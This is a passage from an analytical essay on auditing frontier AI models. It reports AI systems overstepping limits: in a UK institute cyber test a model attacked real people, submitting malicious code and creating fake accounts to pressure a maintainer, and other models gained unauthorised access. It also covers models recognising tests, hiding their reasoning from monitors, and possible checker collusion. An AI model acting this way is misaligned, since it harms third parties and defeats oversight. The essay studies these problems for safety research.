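METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

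These criticisms don't contradict the agreement, because a model can be too weak to do harm even if nobody knows what it would do with more ability. But the argument that a model is too weak gets weaker with every release, and to support it auditors need tests on which models don't already score near the maximum. METR again agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

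### Models that recognise tests

An auditor who wants to know how a model will behave, and not just what it can do, must also consider that the model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, in a March review (METR, 2026), was that test recognition might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations.

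Under the 3/r rule, a model must get through three million conversations without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million. Suppose it does, but it recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300,000 conversations then count as evidence, and they rule out only failure rates above one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the conversations provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use. The auditor usually doesn't know which of these cases applies.

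An accident at the UK institute gave auditors a rare chance to study this. In July 2026 the institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

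Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for this test could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. One explanation is that the model treated everything it found as part of the exercise. The institute checked this in its October study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall. Unless the model disbelieved this information, mistaking the target for a simulation can't explain much of the behaviour.

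When the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Asking a model what is right therefore gives an auditor little evidence of what the model will do during a difficult task.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at spotting tests, or both. Looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test may not separate these explanations, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

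### Using AI to audit AI

Auditors increasingly use AI to run the tests. In a typical automated audit, one model invents a scenario and plays the user, a second model responds, and a third grades the conversation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes two such tools, Petri and Bloom. The second version of Petri added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

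Researchers can measure how well these methods work by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), using a model trained to have a hidden goal. A single AI investigator found the root cause in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. Today's models would probably do better, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, though a model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

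AI's clearest advantage in auditing is the amount it can read. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In August it found a fourth, in a set of records the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then broadened its search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

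At five minutes per flagged record, a person would need about 430 years of full-time work to read them all. Here AI has made it possible to check far more than Fagan's inspectors could.

The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so the search might more easily miss a different kind of incident. The fourth incident was discovered only while staff were collecting records to share with METR. This is a good argument for outside audits, since preparing for one can expose incidents before the auditors read anything.

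Automated attacks on safeguards have improved too. Anthropic aimed to build a system that could find as many ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, three months early, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September and judging the results itself.

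AI monitors apply the same idea to models in use. They read an agent's actions and written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. METR has found gaps in the monitoring of AI agents at leading companies. The method also depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters. METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, which made monitoring that reasoning likely to work.

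By December, reading a model's written reasoning had become a less secure way to audit it. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An audit method can apparently lose its usefulness almost as fast as a test.

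### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's written reasoning leaves things out, auditors can try to look inside it. At each step a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate these numbers into text. It uses two copies of the model:

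1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy's reconstruction gets worse. Training therefore makes the descriptions more informative over time. But it doesn't directly reward them for being true or easy to read, so a description could sound plausible and still mislead. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

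Anthropic used the technique when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it hadn't written that it was. An auditor who read only the model's output would miss these cases. In a benchmark with deliberately misaligned models, AI auditors given these translations did better than those without them, and could succeed even without seeing the data used to train the flaw.

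Lindsey's December update shows how the field has changed. His team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how these interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating the networks' internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is developing monitors that use this method and already run in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

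Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it can measure progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda named Anthropic's study of test recognition in Claude 4.5 Sonnet as one of the cases that had influenced him.

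Some researchers think the retreat from full explanation was premature. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In the last layer of one well-known image network, almost no neurons seemed to make sense. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, at least 99% did. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis.

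If he is right, auditors will have a much better starting point. But they will still have to work out what the neurons do together, just as an engineer checking Volvo's code has to look at the calls between functions as well as each function.

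## Whether the comparison with safety-critical software holds

People disagree about how much AI developers can take from industries such as aviation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes one camp that thinks companies could apply the controls of safety-critical industries to frontier AI with only minor changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends broader habits, such as independent verification and learning from near-misses. A more pessimistic argument treats the record as a warning, and it has four premises:

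1. The need to check AI systems grows faster than the capacity to check them.
2. The shortfall shows up as undetected danger, and not only as cost and delay.
3. The remedies that worked elsewhere (written requirements, a small critical core, slow change and long service records) are missing or weak for general-purpose models.
4. Automated checking won't grow fast enough to close the gap.

If all four are true, undetected danger will build up as AI spreads. If any one is false, the argument fails.

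### Whether demand outgrows supply

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make an economic case that the comparison holds. In their model, the cost of doing a task with AI keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less, because people have limited time. AI can therefore take on new tasks faster than people can afford to check them. They also expect a shortage of people qualified to check, because junior staff become experts by doing routine work, and a company that automates this work trains fewer experts. But the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how fast automation or verification is growing.

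There is some evidence from code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, code output was rising while human review comments per line were falling. Comments were much rarer still on code from accounts that run fleets of AI agents. The fall may mean that reviewers are paying less attention, but it could also be because AI writes longer code or because automated tools catch the simple problems first. Reviewing a project's code is only a small part of auditing the model it produces.

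A more basic problem is that nobody has defined complexity for a trained model. Lines of code have no clear counterpart in one. Auditors don't read parameters one by one, and doubling the number of parameters doesn't double the number of functions to check. Sheard and colleagues counted the ways errors spread between the components of an aircraft system, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of components.

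The need for human checking could also grow much more slowly than AI's output. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people concentrate on decisions, which are rare, and leave most individual changes to mechanical checks. If an AI agent makes a thousand edits to carry out one decision, a person might need to examine only the decision.

This works if people can tell which changes contain a decision. The FAA didn't recognise how much MCAS had changed on the 737 MAX, and a small change to a model's training data could be just as easy to overlook. Demand for checking is probably growing faster than supply, but we don't know by how much.

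### How fast auditors would have to improve

Tate's model of supply and demand can show what different growth rates would require. To hold the ratio of demand to capacity steady, productivity has to grow each year by:

(1 + growth in demand) / (1 + growth in workforce) − 1

The table uses two rates of workforce growth, Tate's 5% and a more generous 50%. The last two columns assume that the workforce grows at 5% and that auditors can do all the necessary work at the start.

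| Yearly growth in demand | Productivity growth needed, workforce +5% | Productivity growth needed, workforce +50% | Work per auditor after three years | Share of the work AI must do by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.5% | None | 1.3 times | 24% |
| 100% | 90% | 33% | 6.9 times | 86% |
| 300% | 281% | 167% | 55 times | 98% |

The last column assumes that people do their remaining share of the work no faster than before. If demand doubles every year, that share has to fall to about one-seventh within three years. In Tate's projection, the ratio of demand to capacity doubles every 13 years. If auditors' productivity grows only as fast as he assumed for programmers, the ratio doubles every 14 months when demand grows by 100% a year, and about every six months when demand grows by 300%.

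*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for how much work gets checked when machines can't check all of it. If machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. That figure makes the checking look better than it is, because the unchecked 40% consists entirely of work that needed a person to check it.

Computing power is a poor proxy for audit work, so the four- to fivefold yearly growth in the computing power used to train frontier models is not a good reason to choose the 300% row. By the 3/r rule, the number of test conversations an auditor needs depends on the failure rate they want to rule out, not on the model's size. If twice as many people use the same model and society tolerates the same number of failures, the acceptable rate halves and the test has to be twice as long. Letting an agent send emails also creates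 new hazards to check, even if the model is not retrained. But a developer who trains a larger model in the same way may be able to reuse most of the old tests.

*The Verification Tax* (2026) analyses how accuracy and time affect the work of auditing a model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its formulas imply that when a model's error rate halves, an auditor needs four times as many labelled examples to learn anything useful. Audit results also go out of date as conditions change. If an auditor can tolerate an error of two percentage points and calibration drifts by half a point a month, the audit stays valid for four months. In the paper's examples, audits stay valid for anywhere from months for medical AI to hours for financial trading.

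A better measure would include the safety claims a developer makes, the number of settings in which each has to hold, and the hours auditors spend on them. Without that information, readers can't tell from the table which row is closest to reality.

### Whether the shortfall stays hidden

A lack of checking doesn't have to put anyone in danger. The EU extended its deadlines when it had too few assessors for medical devices, EASA restricts learned components to less critical functions, and California barred Waymo from its freeways. Governments could similarly make AI developers wait for an audit or limit what an unaudited model may do.

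Tate considered this kind of solution for defence software. He said the obvious short-term answer to a shortage was to ask for less software, but he doubted that the Defense Department would accept this, because it saw software as vital to its technological advantage. He also expected the armed services and contractors to find ways around any limit. AI companies with strong competitors have similar reasons to resist delay.

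A shortage of auditors delays a product only if the product has to wait for an audit. Catalini and colleagues argue that releasing unverified AI can be rational for a company, because it keeps the profits while other people bear much of the risk. METR can publish its criticisms of a model, but it can't stop the model's release.

Checking can also become a formality inside a company. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes a reviewer who receives decisions faster than he or she can understand them, and who keeps approving them but relies increasingly on indirect signs that all is well. If each decision needs ten minutes of thought and 60 arrive every hour, a reviewer who keeps up can spend only one minute on each, but the records will show 60 approvals an hour and no backlog.

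Bodkin and colleagues see signs of this in AI research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work, where "leading" means that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the output. They point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the result.

Harm can increase while checking improves. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI helps companies submit three times as many applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), even though the agency has no delays and its accuracy figures are better than ever.

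Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, so that a lack of understanding would cause a visible delay instead of going unnoticed. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until they could. Checking a sample would take far less work than reviewing everything. But the people audited wouldn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody in the field understands, so they could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

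Whether a shortfall stays hidden therefore depends more on the rules than on the technology. The pessimists are mostly right about this for now, because developers can usually release a model before outsiders finish checking it.

### Safety cases and written requirements

Safety engineers often connect requirements to evidence with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

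*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that safety cases for AI leave out much of what makes the method useful. The usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence.

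They want developers to identify hazards before training and record what they do about each one for as long as the model is in use. For example, a model may learn about biological weapons from its training data. The developer can't remove all the relevant text, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds further safeguards, and someone has to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

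Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. They are probably right that this would be better than testing at the end, but the developer still wouldn't know how much each safeguard reduces the risk. They also acknowledge that AI has no established standards for deriving detailed safety requirements, and that formal methods will probably be difficult to apply to general-purpose models.

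### Guaranteed safe AI and the small critical core

Guaranteed safe AI is the most ambitious attempt to give AI both a specification and a small critical core. The AI can act on the world only through a gatekeeper that checks its proposals, so people have to trust the gatekeeper but not the AI. The gatekeeper has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. If an AI proposes how to run a power grid, the world model gives the range of loads each line might carry, the specification forbids overloads, and the verifier rejects any plan that could cause one.

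In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that a proof covers a model of the world, not the world itself. His example is Mars missions, where by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. He also argues that the most serious AI threats involve people, whom nobody can model precisely. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't misinform anyone, engineers would have to know who will read it and what they will do with it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he thinks formal verification only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would prefer people to spend the time studying threats directly.

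*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. If measurements start to differ from the model's predictions, a monitor can switch to a backup. This is a good reply for power grids and supply chains, which engineers understand well. But the paper accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe.

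The main programme in this field, run by the British government research funding agency ARIA, has also changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to develop specialised AI for its tools. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now builds tools that help AI write formally verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. These tools could make the world much harder for a dangerous AI to attack, but they don't certify the AI.

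A more modest version puts a small verified boundary around an AI agent. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves that an agent can't take certain actions, whatever the model inside it outputs. A boundary could, for example, stop an agent from deleting any file outside one folder. The method covers only rules about the agent's actions and the state of the system, so if the agent is allowed to send emails, the boundary can't generally distinguish a helpful email from a manipulative one.

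*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring was the only approach already working in commercial products, and that it gives guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead. In one experiment, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't make agents reliably complete tasks safely. The survey also found that when AI translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning.

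*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists another option, which is to extract part of what a model has learned and rewrite it as verified code. This might work for steering a rocket, but it is much less likely to work for recognising a face, which people can do without being able to write down how.

So a small critical core is possible for some uses of a general-purpose model, especially where the model's actions are few and easy to describe. The core can protect users less when they want to give the model more freedom.

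### Service records for systems that change

AI systems don't change slowly, since developers replace their best models within months. Whether they have comparable service records is harder to judge, because AI models accumulate use much faster than aircraft do. A popular chatbot can have three million conversations in less than a day, which would be enough to rule out a failure rate above one in a million if there were no failures and someone would have noticed any that occurred.

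That condition is hard to meet. A plane crash is obvious, but a subtle flaw in code that a chatbot wrote may go unnoticed for years. Service records are therefore useful for assessing frequent, visible failures, such as wrong answers that users report. They are much less useful for predicting whether a model would help with a rare attack, or how it would behave with more power than anyone has yet given it.

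### Whether AI can close the gap

The best reason to doubt the pessimistic argument is that AI progress also improves the checkers. A company can run thousands of AI reviewers at once, which was never possible with human inspectors. Ammann accepts that verification has fallen behind AI's output but expects AI to make formal proof much faster and cheaper.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that every sound automated verifier faces some cases that are too complex to settle with its rules, however much computing power it has. This matters little to engineers who can choose a design that is easy to verify, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't choose its design.

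Where no proof is possible, one AI has to judge another's work, and the two may share faults. If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if 5% of flaws are invisible to both, they miss at least 5%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't catch those flaws. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots create false confidence.

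Different models can share faults too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the example of a human reviewer and a second model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a telecoms engineer argued that separate AI systems should produce code and the safeguards around it, just as developers shouldn't test their own work. Such separation is sensible but doesn't guarantee independence, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 versions of one program. Auditors can measure the overlap by planting known errors and seeing which ones every reviewer misses.

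*Flow-by-Flow* argues that if people remain accountable, each layer of AI review needs another check, until the last check falls to a person with limited time. That person can examine a sample, so the work doesn't have to grow as fast as the AI's output. But the sample may contain very few errors, and human inspectors are more likely to miss errors when they are rare.

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. One approach is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites mathematical work on the conditions under which debate stays reliable even when a model makes deliberately confusing arguments. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production, though developers do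 use simpler AI monitors.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, allowing intermediate models to supervise one another in steps where that helped:

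| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. But the games are simple, and researchers told the models to act deceptively, so the percentages are weak evidence about real oversight. Still, in every game except Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent, so oversight may keep working if the overseer stays close enough in ability to the model it supervises.

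If an AI and its checker shared aims, that would be a more serious problem than shared faults. A faulty program doesn't try to avoid detection, so a good test record is evidence about how it will behave later. A deceptive model could behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm, and an AI checker with the same aims could deliberately ignore the evidence. Engels and colleagues note that they assume the two debaters in their debates really oppose each other, but that advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge.

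An auditor could avoid this by using an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust, but that widens the gap in ability and makes the checker less likely to understand what it is checking. Proof checkers don't face this trade-off because they are simple programs with no aims of their own, but they can check only what someone has specified.

Even a small chance of failure adds up if developers have to rely on such oversight for every new generation of models. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control would last if a single failure were permanent. If each generation had a 5% chance of escaping oversight and a new one arrived every four months, the chance that developers were still in control would fall to half after about four and a half years (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5). Nobody knows the real probability, and today's models are probably too weak for one failure to be permanent.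 But as models become more capable, a checking method that usually works may no longer be enough.
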